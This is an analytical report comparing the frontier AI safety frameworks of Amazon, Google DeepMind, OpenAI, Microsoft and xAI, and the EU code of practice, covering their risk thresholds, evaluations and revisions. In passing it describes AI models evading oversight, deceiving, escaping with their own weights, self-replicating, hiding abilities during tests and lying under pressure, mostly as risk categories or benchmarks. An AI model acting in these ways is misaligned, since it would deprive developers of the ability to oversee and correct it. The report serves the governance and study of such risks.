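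Google DeepMind's and Amazon's thresholds differ most on AI research. Google DeepMind's levels start at acceleration, whereas Amazon has no threshold below full automation. As a rough illustration, suppose a model does part of the research work instantly while people do the rest at their old pace. Research will go twice as fast once the model does half the work, and three times as fast once it does two-thirds. The model reaches Amazon's threshold only if it does all the work, including deployment, and the resulting models will pose severe risk. Amazon's threshold is stricter than Google DeepMind's upper level in one respect, because it has no condition about cost. A model that automated everything at prohibitive cost would cross Amazon's threshold but not Google DeepMind's upper level.

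Amazon and Google disagree partly about what makes automated research dangerous. Amazon worries that it will produce models that are better at helping with weapons or cyberattacks. If that is the only danger, a lower threshold adds little, because Amazon will test each new model against the other two thresholds anyway. Google also worries that faster research may reduce society's ability to manage the risks of AI. If speed matters, Amazon's threshold would be reached too late, because research could go many times faster while people still did a small part of it.

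### What Amazon kept and what it left out

Amazon tests a model in two stages. In a "maximal capability evaluation" it looks for "the outer bounds" of the model's critical abilities. If the model has reached a threshold, Amazon adds protections and runs a "safeguards evaluation" to check that they are adequate. It uses automated benchmarks, expert red-teaming and uplift studies, and expects that a single test will seldom be conclusive. It tests during training, before release, and before any major update that could make a released model meaningfully more capable.

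Google DeepMind's version 2.0 has a counterpart to each of Amazon's stages, under a different name. Its testers give a model scaffolding, software that lets it use tools and work through longer tasks, so that they don't underestimate its capabilities. Its safety case serves much the same purpose as Amazon's safeguards evaluation, but it is an argument rather than a test and also covers how likely misuse is.

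| Attached to CCLs in version 2.0 | Amazon, February 2025 |
|---|---|
| Tests with scaffolding, to bring out more of a model's ability | Maximal capability evaluation |
| Safety case for the safeguards, which a governance body reviews before general release | Safeguards evaluation, which senior leaders review before release |
| Alert threshold below the level | None |
| Two levels each for cyber and AI research | One threshold per domain |
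| A RAND security level for each misuse CCL | One general set of security measures |
| Levels for deceptive models | None |

Two of these gaps are weak evidence of what Amazon chose to leave out. Version 1.0 of Google DeepMind's framework, the only version Amazon had much time to study, did not match security levels to CCLs either, and it mentioned misaligned AI only as a topic for future work. The safety margin and the lower level for AI research had been public since May 2024, so Amazon either decided against them or worked mainly from other texts.

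The missing margin matters less to Amazon than it would to a company that tested only at long intervals. Amazon tests every frontier model before release, so no model should reach the public without being checked against the thresholds. But a margin also gives a company time to prepare. A model can cross a threshold during training, when someone could already steal its weights. Without advance warning, the company has to strengthen its security while already holding a model that needs the extra protection.

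Amazon describes its security in some detail, including isolated networks, encrypted model data and background checks on staff, but doesn't say whether security would differ between thresholds. Google DeepMind, by contrast, wanted far stronger security for a model that automates AI research than for one that helps with CBRN weapons.

### The case for one bar per domain

Amazon's simpler design has advantages. With one threshold per domain, evaluators have one question to answer about a model in each domain, and an outside group can answer it too. Krishna, Memelli and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon’s Frontier Model Safety Framework*, reported that Amazon gave METR its results on AI research, including transcripts of the model working on machine learning tasks. METR concluded that the model did not cross the threshold. METR would have found it harder to judge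 whether the model had doubled the speed of research at Amazon, since that requires knowing how fast the research would have gone without it.

Google's own revisions strengthen the case. It dropped its separate level for expert bioweapon makers after nine months, and by version 3.0 it too had a single level each for CBRN and cyber, so the finer distinctions were evidently hard to maintain. Its wording also became harder for outsiders to check. Testers can at least approximate whether a novice could reliably produce and deploy a weapon by running an uplift study, but expected harm also depends on estimates about attackers. Amazon also set its one weapons threshold where companies disagree least. The Frontier Model Forum found that companies fully agreed only on measuring uplift for low-skilled people who want biological weapons.

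Simplicity also suits a company whose models are behind the leaders. In June 2026 Peter DeSantis, who runs Amazon's AI work, said that its models "haven't been at the frontier" (Stan, 2026, *Amazon AI chief admits models lag OpenAI and Anthropic*). Such a company can watch stronger models approach a dangerous capability before its own do, which gives it some of the warning that Google DeepMind has to get from a buffer.

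But a single threshold can be easy to check just because models are far below it. In one of the research tasks, Nova 2.0 Lite had to design and train a small language model. It tried one design after another but overlooked the training. Such a model clearly can't replace a research staff. It will be harder to judge a model that can do most of the work, and Amazon has no lower threshold to mark that stage.

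A single threshold can also hide differences within a domain. Nemesys Insights, a firm Amazon hired, tested Nova 2.0 Lite in a study with nearly 800 participants. The firm placed the model below the overall CBRN threshold but found that it gave meaningful help with the scientific and technical parts of planning a radiological attack. Krishna and colleagues reported that Amazon responded with better filters and more monitoring. This was sensible, but the framework did not require it, because the model had not crossed the threshold.

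A single threshold can still be read in more than one way. Amazon's cyber threshold refers to a moderately skilled attacker, but in one passage Krishna and colleagues, who are Amazon staff, described it as enabling a "non-expert" to find and exploit valuable flaws. A non-expert needs more help, so on that reading a model would have to be more capable before it crossed the threshold. Later in the same report they returned to "moderately skilled actors", so "non-expert" may have been a slip. "Material" uplift is vague too. According to the Frontier Model Forum, all the biological thresholds it reviewed depend on a word of this kind, which leaves each developer to judge how much help is too much.

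Amazon's simpler design works well for weapons, where the companies largely agree on what they fear, and reasonably well for cyberattacks. It works badly for AI research, where Amazon could have added a second threshold, set at some degree of acceleration, in a sentence or two. That threshold would have applied to abilities that models are likely to gain long before they can replace every researcher.

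### Amazon's framework and the 2026 laws

Amazon promised to revisit its framework at least once a year and update it as necessary. In November 2025 it was still using the original text. Amazon's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), filed with the OECD, cites the February document and names the same three domains. The Nova 2.0 Lite report of January 2026 also cites that document and applies all three thresholds. Amazon may still have kept its promise, because it could have revisited the framework and decided not to change it.

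State laws have since added requirements. California's SB 53 requires companies to update their frameworks at least once a year and publish any change, with reasons, within thirty days, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). The frameworks must cover models that only employees use, including the risk that such a model will get around the company's internal oversight. New York and Illinois have also passed laws on safety frameworks, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

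Amazon's February 2025 framework would not meet California's rules. It has no threshold for models that evade oversight, and its main commitment covers public deployment rather than use inside the company. If the law applies to Amazon's models, Amazon needs a new version or a second document. METR's list shows no newer version but may be incomplete.

The thresholds matter more now than when Amazon wrote them, because on 1 December 2026 the company released Ergo, a model whose weights anyone can download (Amazon, 2026). On Amazon's own software engineering test, Ergo scored 65.4, ahead of OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.5 (55.3) but well behind Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 (85.3). Amazon can't filter what people do with Ergo on their own computers, and users may be able to train away its refusals. A safeguards evaluation is therefore of little use for such a model, and safety depends almost entirely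 on the maximal capability evaluation. Amazon has to be right that the model is below all three thresholds and will stay there after other people train it further. A margin below each threshold would allow for some error, and it is more important here because Amazon can't recall downloaded copies.

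## Tracked categories and four risk levels: OpenAI and Microsoft

OpenAI's 2023 framework and Microsoft's 2025 framework rate a model on a four-level scale in each domain, whereas Amazon checks it against a single threshold. Microsoft kept OpenAI's two rounds of scoring and limit for release, but it redefined the levels and set no separate rule on further development at the "critical" level.

### OpenAI's scheme, step by step

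OpenAI first chose four categories of risk to track: cybersecurity, CBRN threats, persuasion and model autonomy. It described them as the smallest set of "tripwires" for any catastrophe it could reasonably foresee. Autonomy included self-replication and AI research, and persuasion included deception. The scorecard had a fifth line for "unknown unknowns", dangers that nobody had identified yet, and OpenAI asked its Preparedness team to look for them.

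OpenAI graded the categories separately because a model's abilities don't all improve at the same rate. A higher level in any one category was enough to trigger the rules. Separate categories also let specialists design the tests and the company add safeguards against one danger without restricting the whole model.

OpenAI set four risk levels for persuasion. A low-risk model writes about as persuasively as a low-quality article, and a medium-risk one as persuasively as an ordinary newspaper op-ed. A high-risk model matches a "country-wide change agent", and a critical-risk one can persuade almost anyone to act against their own interest. OpenAI also considered cost, because persuasive writing normally takes human labour, but a model can produce anything up to its own level for almost nothing. It compared a medium-risk model to a large, very cheap and moderately skilled workforce.

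Testers then gave the model a pre-mitigation score, using the unprotected and specially tuned versions so that the score reflected the worst case OpenAI knew of. They ran the same evaluations again with safeguards in place to produce the post-mitigation score. OpenAI planned to repeat the tests whenever effective compute more than doubled, whereas Google DeepMind chose a sixfold increase five months later.

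The first score determined how well OpenAI had to protect the model's weights, and the second determined what it could do with the model.

| Highest score in any category | If this is the score before safeguards | If this is the score after safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Low or medium | No additional rule | OpenAI may release the model and develop it further |
| High | OpenAI must harden its security against theft | No release, but development may continue |
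| Critical | OpenAI also needs dependable evidence that the model won't begin critical-risk tasks unless told to | No release, and no further development except to make the model safer |

OpenAI counted limiting access to trusted users as a possible safeguard. The second score therefore applied to a model in a particular setting, and the same model could in principle score medium if released to a few vetted laboratories and high if released to the general public.

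The rules applied to forecasts too. In one of OpenAI's two worked examples, staff discover a better prompting technique and predict that a model still in training will reach critical in cybersecurity within six months. OpenAI stops training the model until safeguards can keep its score with safeguards at high or below, and strengthens security against the new kinds of thief it would attract. In the other example, a finished model scores high in persuasion. OpenAI secures the weights against theft, probably by foreign disinformation groups, and adds safeguards until the model's score with them falls to medium. It releases the model after an outside audit confirms the result.

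The consequences followed almost automatically from the scores, which were a matter of judgement. A Safety Advisory Group assessed the evidence and made recommendations. The chief executive, or someone they named, made the decisions and could do so without the group, but the board could reverse them.

An early reaction on the Effective Altruism Forum, *OpenAI Preparedness Framework*, approved of committing in advance to tie release and development to test results, but expressed hope that OpenAI would lower the thresholds in the final version. The "high" threshold matters most in this design because OpenAI could release anything below it.

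### Microsoft's version of the scale

The table sets the first versions of the two frameworks side by side.

| Feature | OpenAI, December 2023 | Microsoft, February 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Name for the risk areas | Tracked Risk Categories | Tracked high-risk capabilities |
| Risk areas | Cybersecurity, CBRN, persuasion, model autonomy | Offensive cyberoperations, CBRN weapons, advanced autonomy |
| Grades | Low, medium, high, critical | Low, medium, high, critical |
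| First score | Tests without safeguards | Tests, plus a judgement about factors outside the model |
| Second score | The same tests, with safeguards | A new evaluation, with safeguards |
| Highest second score for release | Medium | Medium |
| Highest second score for further development | High | No fixed grade |
| Who decides on release | The chief executive or a delegate | Executive officers or their delegates |

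The two frameworks differ most in the effect of a "critical" rating. At OpenAI, a high rating after safeguards blocked release, while a critical one also blocked further development. Microsoft's appendix gives high and critical models the same entry, "Further review and mitigations required", and Microsoft must bring either kind down to medium before release. The two ratings differ only in the security they require, and Microsoft had not yet worked out all the measures that critical models would need. It promises to pause work if it finds a risk it cannot control, whatever the model's rating.

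Microsoft also changed the meaning of the pre-mitigation score while keeping the name. OpenAI based the score on a model without safeguards, but Microsoft also considers "the impact of potential system-level mitigations" and of institutions that might prevent harm. A filter that Microsoft expects to add could therefore lower the score, and with it the security the model gets, although a filter doesn't help once someone has stolen the weights.

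Microsoft's definition of low CBRN risk has a similar problem. A model qualifies if it gives only public information, but also if it "does not respond" to questions about CBRN attacks. Testers can learn little from a refusal about what the model knows. OpenAI's definition covered only the information a model could provide. But Microsoft's testers try to bring out a model's full ability, which should get past most refusals, so the wording may make little difference in practice.

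### "High" and "critical" in three domains

Microsoft kept the grades but wrote new definitions for them. The table shortens the definitions of the two upper grades.

| Domain and grade | OpenAI, December 2023 | Microsoft, February 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| CBRN, high | Enables an expert to develop a novel threat, or gives anyone with basic training enough help to create a threat | Gives meaningful uplift to an expert with a novel threat, or to a medium-skilled person with a known one |
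| CBRN, critical | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel threat, enables anyone to create a known one, or completes the engineering or synthesis without human help | Gives meaningful uplift to an expert with a highly dangerous novel threat, or significantly lowers the barriers to a low-skilled person with a known one |
| Cyber, high | Finds high-value flaws in hardened targets and shows how to exploit them, or carries out a whole operation from a detailed plan, without human help | Gives meaningful uplift to a low- to medium-skilled person who wants to carry out highly disruptive or destructive attacks |
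| Cyber, critical | Finds and exploits unknown flaws of every severity in all software, or devises and carries out novel attacks on hardened targets from a general goal | Gives meaningful uplift to a low-skilled person who wants to find and exploit major flaws, or enables a well-resourced expert to use novel strategies against hardened targets |
| Autonomy, high | Does open-ended machine learning work that is a significant step towards self-improvement | Does a range of tasks that would take a person several days, or the vast majority of coding tasks at expert level |
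| Autonomy, critical | Survives and replicates profitably, escapes with its own weights, or does AI research fully autonomously | Fully automates AI research and development at a fraction of the cost of human labour |

The CBRN definitions are the most alike. Both companies consider two kinds of user, an expert with a new threat and a less skilled person with a known one, and reserve the top grade for a "highly dangerous" new threat or a user with very little skill. The shared structure and phrase strengthen the case that Microsoft worked from OpenAI's scale.

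The two companies could still grade the same model differently. Microsoft's medium-skilled person has a scientific or technical education, while OpenAI's example was someone with an introductory biology course. The better-educated person needs less help, so Microsoft could grade a weaker model as high. On the other hand, Microsoft's definition covers developing and delivering the weapon, while OpenAI's covers only creating it. It is also unclear whether Microsoft would count OpenAI's biology student as low-skilled. If it does, Microsoft could grade a model as critical that OpenAI would have graded high.

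In cybersecurity, OpenAI considered mainly what a model could do without human help, while Microsoft considers how much the model helps a person. The difference is clearest at the critical level, where Microsoft kept most of OpenAI's phrase about novel strategies against "hardened targets" but set a lower threshold. OpenAI's definition required the model to devise and carry out the strategies itself, while Microsoft's requires only that the model enable an expert to do so.

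Microsoft's top two cyber risk levels are also hard to rank. A model rated high helps with highly disruptive attacks, for example by finding chains of unknown flaws. A model rated critical may only help a low-skilled person exploit "major vulnerabilities", which need not be unknown and might lead to less damage, so some models could fit the critical definition without fitting the high one. This has little effect on release, because Microsoft has to reduce the risk before releasing a model at either level.

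For autonomy, Microsoft apparently took the critical level from OpenAI and its definition from Google DeepMind. A model reaches this level in Microsoft's framework if it can automate AI research "at a fraction of human labor costs". Google DeepMind had used almost the same words for its upper AI research level in May 2024, while OpenAI had no similar phrase. Microsoft left out the other two ways a model could reach critical under OpenAI's framework, self-replication and escape. It had also dropped persuasion, so its 2025 framework had little on AI systems that act against their developers' wishes.

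Microsoft's other autonomy grades are largely its own. A model graded low can do software tasks that take a person less than an hour. One graded medium can do tasks that take a few hours but needs help with complex errors, and one graded high can do several days' work. Testers can measure task length more easily than "a significant step" towards self-improvement, but Microsoft does not specify how it would grade a model that could do one day's work, which falls between medium and high.

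### Screening, deeper assessment and the weighing of benefits

OpenAI planned to test its models directly for the tracked dangers. Microsoft develops many models, most of them for speed or low cost, and it added a less demanding preliminary screen to decide which ones need such tests. In February 2025 the screen applied to any model that Microsoft was optimising for frontier capabilities or otherwise expected to have them, and to any model whose initial training used more than 10^26 arithmetic operations.

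The screen uses public measures of general ability as a warning sign. Microsoft chose six abilities that it considers precursors of the dangerous ones:

- general reasoning
- scientific and mathematical reasoning
- reasoning over long texts
- spatial understanding
- planning and use of tools
- advanced software engineering

A benchmark qualifies only if the best models typically score below 70 percent, because a test that every leading model passes can't be used to distinguish between them. Microsoft runs the screen during initial training, after initial training, and before release, then at least every six months.

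In 2025 a model went on to the second stage if it showed "frontier capabilities". Microsoft defined these in a footnote as a significant jump ahead of the best existing models in one of the six abilities, or a lead over them in most of the six. On a literal reading, a Microsoft model that only equalled the best existing models would skip the deeper assessment, even if it deserved a high grade in biology.

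The rule makes some sense, because if people can already use the rival's model, a second one like it adds little danger. But this holds only if the rival's model is just as easy to misuse. If the rival filters its model's answers, or offers it only to trusted customers, an untested model of equal ability could do real harm. General benchmarks may also miss a model with unusual skill in one hazardous subject. Microsoft called these benchmarks the most useful indicators then available and planned to move towards testing for the dangers directly.

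The second stage is closer to OpenAI's evaluations. Testers try to bring out the model's full ability, and Microsoft then makes the wider judgement that produces the first score. That judgement is based partly on the model's marginal uplift over what people already have, "including currently available open-weights models". Anthropic's 2023 baseline left out other companies' models. Microsoft's baseline rises as open-weights models improve, so a new model must be more capable to receive the same grade.

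Microsoft also adds a test of benefits against risk, which OpenAI's 2023 scheme did not have. Before release, Microsoft's executive officers receive a recommendation that must argue that safeguards have brought the model to low or medium risk, that its "marginal benefits" outweigh any remaining risk, and that it can be released securely. Because all three are necessary, great benefits can't justify releasing a model that is still high risk. The benefits test can only make the rule stricter, since it could in theory stop the release of a medium-risk model that offers little new.

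It is hard to tell how much stricter this is, because Microsoft does not explain how it measures benefits, whose benefits count, or how to compare them with a small chance of a disaster. A company that has just paid to train a model will seldom conclude that the model has no use. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* counted Microsoft's procedure for release decisions and its independent internal audits among the framework's strengths. However, it found no sign that Microsoft had modelled how the harms might come about or justified its choice of risk areas.

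### The February 2026 revision

Microsoft revised the framework after one year. According to its change log, the update followed new laws in California and New York and the completion of the European code of practice. Microsoft kept the same definitions of all four risk levels for CBRN, cyber and autonomy, although OpenAI had by then dropped the two lower levels. The table lists the main changes to other parts of the framework.

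| Subject | February 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Tracked capabilities | Three, all with grade definitions | Five, three of them with grade definitions |
| Models that Microsoft screens | Those with expected frontier capabilities, or more than 10^26 operations in initial training | Those that the new laws cover, and models that Microsoft substantially fine-tunes |
| "Frontier capabilities" | Defined in a footnote | Still the test for the second stage, but not defined |
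| Repeat of the deeper assessment | At least every six months | When the deployed model's risk profile changes materially |
| Review of the framework | Every six months | At least every twelve months |
| Publication of changes | At once, "where appropriate" | Within 30 days for material changes |
| Modelling of how harm could occur | Not described | For every tracked capability |

Some of these changes make the framework firmer. The 30-day limit replaces a promise that Microsoft could set aside whenever it saw fit. Microsoft also addressed one of the criticisms of the first version by adding risk modelling. It now identifies the most important scenarios and attackers, and the technical obstacles they face, and uses the results to choose its tests. The framework also covers models that Microsoft adapts from other companies, if the adaptation uses more than a third as much computing power as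 the original training. When Microsoft doesn't know the original figure, it assumes 10^25 operations, which puts the threshold at about 3.3 × 10^24.

Other changes make Microsoft's framework looser. Microsoft says the new timing of the deeper assessment follows "emerging industry standards", but a fixed schedule can catch improvements that come from better tools and prompts around an unchanged model. The first screen still runs every six months and may detect some of these improvements. Without the footnote, though, outsiders can't know which result would trigger another full assessment. They could at least read the old definition and see that it had a serious gap.

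### Tracked, but without thresholds

The two additions to Microsoft's list are loss of control and harmful manipulation. Loss of control means a model can undermine human oversight, for example through deception, until people can no longer reliably direct it or shut it down. Harmful manipulation means a model can strategically distort people's behaviour or beliefs at scale. The additions restore much of the content of OpenAI's persuasion and autonomy categories that Microsoft had left out.

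Neither has any grade definitions. Microsoft's appendix has a table for each of the other three capabilities, but for these two it says that Microsoft is "studying and progressing methods". Microsoft assigns the first score for each tracked capability by comparing the model with the thresholds in the appendix. Loss of control has no thresholds there, so a model can't be scored for it this way, and there is no grade for applying the rule that only low and medium models may be released. Elsewhere, Microsoft still promises to decide whether each tracked capability poses a low, medium, high or critical risk, and refers readers to the same appendix for details.

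Tracking still requires Microsoft to model the risks, which guides its red-teaming, and to report on them where regulations require it. Its general promise to pause could also apply, since that doesn't depend on a risk level. But nobody outside the company can say what a model would have to do in either area for Microsoft to withhold it.

Microsoft's reason is that it is still researching how to test for these risks before release and how to set "appropriate risk acceptance criteria". It adds that the danger of manipulation often comes from how a particular product uses a model and interacts with people, which tests of the model alone may miss. It also forbids customers from using its generative AI services for manipulation.

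This reason is plausible, because Microsoft had no firm threshold to borrow. OpenAI had defined four levels of persuasion in 2023 and suggested tests, such as whether a model's political articles change readers' minds more often than articles by people. But it is hard to see how anyone would test for a "country-wide change agent", and OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework in 2025. Google called its levels for misaligned models illustrative.

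A framework can still provide rules for areas without thresholds, however. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists areas that are not ready for thresholds separately, as "Research Categories", and gives a possible response for each. For instance, if a model might be hiding its abilities during tests, OpenAI may assume a cautious upper estimate of what it can do. Microsoft could have written similar provisional responses and used a separate name for these areas, so that "tracked" kept one meaning throughout its framework. Microsoft also gives no date by which it expects to have thresholds.

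### What the lower grades record

A four-level scale can show a model becoming more dangerous before any rule applies. OpenAI gave this as a reason for having grades, saying it wanted to "get in front of escalating threats". Its published scorecards recorded such changes. According to *OpenAI's CBRN tests seem unclear*, OpenAI graded GPT-4o low for CBRN and then o1-preview medium, after finding that the newer model was significantly more useful than Google for helping trained experts plan an attack. The Decoder's *OpenAI classifies o1 AI models as medium risk for persuasion and bioweapons* shows the o1 models at low for autonomy, and OpenAI's *o3-mini System Card* shows a later model at medium.

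None of these steps restricted release. o3-mini was medium overall even before safeguards, so OpenAI could have released it under the framework without any. Only high and critical ratings brought further requirements. Microsoft likewise adds no requirements for low and medium models, which follow the general AI rules that apply to all its models. According to Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report*, those rules include a central review before release.

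*The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (2025) accuses OpenAI of encouraging the release of models with medium capabilities for severe harm, and gives o1's medium grade in persuasion as an example. The example is weak, because that grade meant only that o1 could write about as persuasively as a typical op-ed. CBRN would have been a better example, because a model graded medium in that category gives real help to experts. OpenAI accepted that risk on the grounds that experts already have the knowledge and have reputations to lose.

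In April 2025 OpenAI removed the low and medium risk levels because they were "not operationally involved" in its work. Its rules did not depend on those levels, but outsiders could use them to follow changes below High. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* criticised Amazon for having only one threshold per domain, and cited High and Critical as the kind of gradation it lacked. A company with only those two levels, as OpenAI now has, can satisfy that criticism without publishing anything about changes below High.

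Microsoft kept all four grades but gets less information from the lower two than OpenAI did. A model receives a grade only if it moves past the first screen to a deeper evaluation. Testers then look for tracked capabilities "at high or critical levels", so they have less reason to separate low from medium carefully.

Even when assigned carefully, a medium grade covers a wide range. In CBRN, it runs from a model that saves an expert some time to one that can almost guide a beginner. METR notes that OpenAI found unprotected versions of its deep research model to be "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats, which put them at the top of the medium range, just short of high.

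## xAI: benchmark scores first, then the wording of the European code

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company and the maker of the Grok models, set limits on benchmark scores in its 2025 frameworks, whereas Amazon and Microsoft describe dangerous abilities in words. The 2025 frameworks used little of the leading companies' language. In June 2026 xAI dropped the score limits and took most of its process from the EU code, which builds on the same ideas as the leading companies' frameworks.

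### The February 2025 draft

xAI was one of the companies that accepted the Seoul commitments. xAI (2025) dated the first draft of its Risk Management Framework 10 February 2025, the day the Paris summit opened, and xAI (2025) dated another draft ten days later. The framework would apply only to future models that xAI had not begun to develop. xAI promised an updated version within three months.

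The draft covers malicious use and loss of control. Under malicious use, xAI focused on requests with a real chance of leading to more than a hundred deaths or $1 billion in damage, through weapons of mass destruction or cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. It listed six benchmarks for these risks. Each threshold was left as "X%" with an example figure, and xAI planned to set the actual figures later.

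| Benchmark | What it tests | Example threshold | Score given for comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | Practical laboratory skills in virology | 15% | Expert virologists 22.1%, best language models 35.4% |
| WMDP-Bio | Knowledge close to hazardous biology | 65% | GPT-4, 82.2% |
| LAB-Bench ProtocolQA | Repairing altered laboratory protocols | 50% | Human experts, 79% |
| BioLP-bench | Finding the mistake in an altered protocol | 20% | Average expert, 38.4% |
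| Cybench | Forty professional-level hacking challenges | 30% | Leading model of 2024, 35% |
| WMDP-Cyber | Knowledge close to hazardous cyber skills | 50% | GPT-4, 55.3% |

For loss of control, xAI proposed using MASK, a benchmark that compares a model's answer to a neutral question with its answer under pressure to lie. The example limit was a lying rate below 50 percent. xAI also wanted to measure what a model values. A model would fail, for instance, if its preferences correlated positively with gaining coercive power, or if it scored 0.2 or less for corrigibility, its willingness to let people change its values.

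xAI used its thresholds to judge whether safeguards were good enough, whereas a Google DeepMind model that reaches a threshold may need more protection. xAI considered its safeguards "adequate only if" Grok's scores stayed within the limits. The nearest equivalent is OpenAI's post-mitigation score. xAI intended to have adequate safeguards before general release, so a model over a limit should not have been released. But xAI allowed for exceptions where the benefits outweighed the risk, such as a model that would help cyber defenders more than attackers.

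The example limits for misuse were fairly strict. All six were below the comparison scores, and a model as good as the best of January 2025 would have had to cut its virology score by more than half to meet the limit.

However, a low score may reflect only refusals, so it means much more if skilled testers have first tried to break the safeguards. xAI promised such testing by its own staff and outsiders, but did not make the thresholds depend on it.

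### Two numbers in August 2025

The update came after six months instead of three. On 20 August, xAI (2025) published a Risk Management Framework for its existing models. It set two numerical "risk acceptance criteria" for deployment. A model had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions on an internal biology and chemistry benchmark, which xAI had built with the biosecurity group SecureBio, and its dishonesty rate on MASK had to be below 1 in 2. xAI planned to add other criteria.

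xAI dropped the rest of the February numbers. It kept five of the six misuse benchmarks as tests, without limits, and replaced the tests of a model's values with one for sycophancy, or excessive flattery. It set no limit for cyberattacks either. Outside testers had found its models less capable than a human professional at long chains of exploits, so xAI relied on training and instructing the models to refuse clearly criminal requests.

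The promises also became weaker. xAI removed the "adequate only if" rule and wrote that the need for certain safeguards "may depend" on benchmark results. In February it said it would immediately notify the police of an imminent catastrophe, but in August it said it "may" do so if it decides this is warranted. The August version was stricter on one point. In February, xAI said it might release a cyber model that helped defenders, but in August it considered releasing such a model only to certain trusted parties.

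The August version had a better account of biological and chemical weapons, with five critical steps: planning, getting around controls on supplies, acquiring materials, understanding how to alter traits such as transmissibility, and carrying out the laboratory work. Filters detect these subjects in conversations and block the answers. Google DeepMind had similarly looked for the abilities an attacker lacks. But xAI credits the steps to work with SecureBio, RAND and two other organizations, so they are weak evidence of borrowing from Google DeepMind.

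xAI did acknowledge one debt to a leading company. Its sycophancy test uses a setting that Anthropic introduced. That is borrowing of a research method, though, and xAI gave the test no threshold.

### Whether the numbers helped

Early readers of the draft disagreed about its numerical limits. Some preferred them to other companies' vaguer thresholds because anyone with access to the model and the test can check a score. Others accepted that the limits were low but doubted that xAI's safeguards would withstand a serious attempt to bypass them, or that its tests would reveal this weakness.

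The Future of Life Institute compared the August version of xAI's framework with those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. It found that the three leading companies defined their thresholds mostly in words, and that Anthropic and OpenAI did not clearly link them to particular tests. xAI's two thresholds were numerical, so an outsider could tell whether Grok had passed, but neither number corresponded to a specific threat or determined which safeguards xAI would use.

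AI Lab Watch's *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* was harsher, arguing that the framework would reduce risk very little and that MASK has "almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment". This objection is hard to answer, because MASK measures whether a model lies when a prompt pushes it to. A model that would sabotage its developer's safety work might still do well, especially if it recognised the test. The limit is also generous, since a model can lie in 49 cases out of 100 and still pass. xAI had offered the same figure as an example in February and never tightened it.

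The misuse limit is more relevant, but 1 in 20 is less strict than it sounds. If each attempt at a forbidden question had an independent 5 percent chance of success, a user would probably get an answer within fourteen attempts. Real attempts are not independent, and xAI's failures might all have been on a few harmless questions. But to stop a determined attacker, a company needs to know how its safeguards perform under sustained attack, and xAI did not specify that its limit applied under those conditions.

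xAI's framework was therefore easier to check than its peers' and worse in most other respects. A good threshold needs both a description of the danger and a way to measure it.

### A new name in December

On 30 December 2025, xAI (2025) renamed the document the Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework and said it complied with California's new frontier AI law. The company kept the two numbers and still planned to add others.

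xAI replaced its own idea of a catastrophe with a legal definition, which covers a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than fifty people or does over $1 billion in damage, including one in which a model evades its developer's control. xAI also began to review risks such as evasion of oversight before using a model extensively inside the company.

The December text refers to good practice from the Frontier Model Forum, including its red-teaming protocols. This is the first time xAI's framework mentions the Forum, the industry body whose definitions Amazon had used. xAI removed the reference six months later.

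### The EU code and where it came from

The EU's AI Act requires companies with the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", which include large-scale harm to public health, safety and fundamental rights. The code of practice, which the European Commission published on 10 July 2025, is a voluntary way to show that they comply. According to the Commission, its safety chapter concerns only a few companies. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, thought the code might shape expectations outside Europe.

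Independent experts led the drafting of the European code for nine months. In a statement accompanying the text in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they describe several rounds of drafts, with comments from AI companies, civil society and other experts. They assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have to meet the obligations.

A company following the code identifies the systemic risks of its model, analyses each one and decides whether it is acceptable. If it isn't, the company adds safeguards and assesses the risk again. To decide, it uses "systemic risk tiers" that it defines in advance. The tiers must be measurable, be based on the model's capabilities, and include at least one that the model hasn't reached. The company explains which safeguards each tier requires and estimates when its models will pass the highest tier they have reached. A safety margin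 allows for weak tests, later improvements to the model and safeguards that fail.

Much of this resembles the leading companies' frameworks. A risk tier serves the same purpose as a capability threshold, the safety margin has much the same purpose as Google DeepMind's buffer, and the company stops if the safeguards aren't good enough. The Oxford governance research group AIGI (2025) discusses the draft code's risk tiers together with the leading companies' initiatives. The European think tank interface (2025) presents the code as the latest in a series of measures that includes the Seoul commitments.

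The drafters most likely started from the existing scheme and made it stricter. By the time they finished, the leading companies had been publishing frameworks of this kind for well over a year, and AI companies had commented on the drafts. None of this proves that the drafters took a particular passage from a particular company, and risk tiers and acceptance criteria also have a long history in other industries.

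AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* identifies two of the code's stricter requirements. Companies typically only compared test results with capability thresholds, but the code also requires them to estimate the probability and severity of harm. They must also decide in advance which capabilities would be unacceptable, so that they have less discretion when a model is ready for release.

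### The June 2026 framework, phrase by phrase

xAI (2026) put a new version of its framework into effect on 30 June. It is the newest known version. SpaceX's AI unit now goes by the name SpaceXAI, according to Peers, in *SpaceX Makes AI Advances, With a Little Help From Cursor*, but no framework under that name is known.

xAI acknowledges the code in two footnotes. One is attached to its definition of harmful manipulation, for the terminology, and the other to the "early analysis" from which xAI says it derived four main risk domains. The code had already listed those domains, and signatories must assess all four whatever their own analysis finds. xAI's other borrowing from the code is extensive but has no footnotes.

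| Part of the process | EU code | xAI, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | Compile a list, analyse "relevant characteristics", pick out the systemic risks, develop scenarios | The same steps in the same order, with "taxonomy" for "list" |
| Analysing risks | Five elements | The same five in the same order |
| Testing the model | Eight examples, from "Q&A sets" to "proxy evaluations for classified materials" | The same eight in the same order |
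| Heading for the decision | "Systemic risk acceptance determination" | The same |
| Allowing for error | "Safety margin" | "Margin of security", and later "safety margins" |
| Condition for going ahead | "Will only proceed" if the risks are acceptable | The same |
| If the risks are not acceptable | "Will" withhold, restrict, withdraw or recall the model as necessary, add safeguards and reassess | "May" limit features to trusted parties, add controls for some users or reassess |
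| Protecting the model | A "Security Goal" that names the likely attackers | The same, with state-sponsored attackers added |

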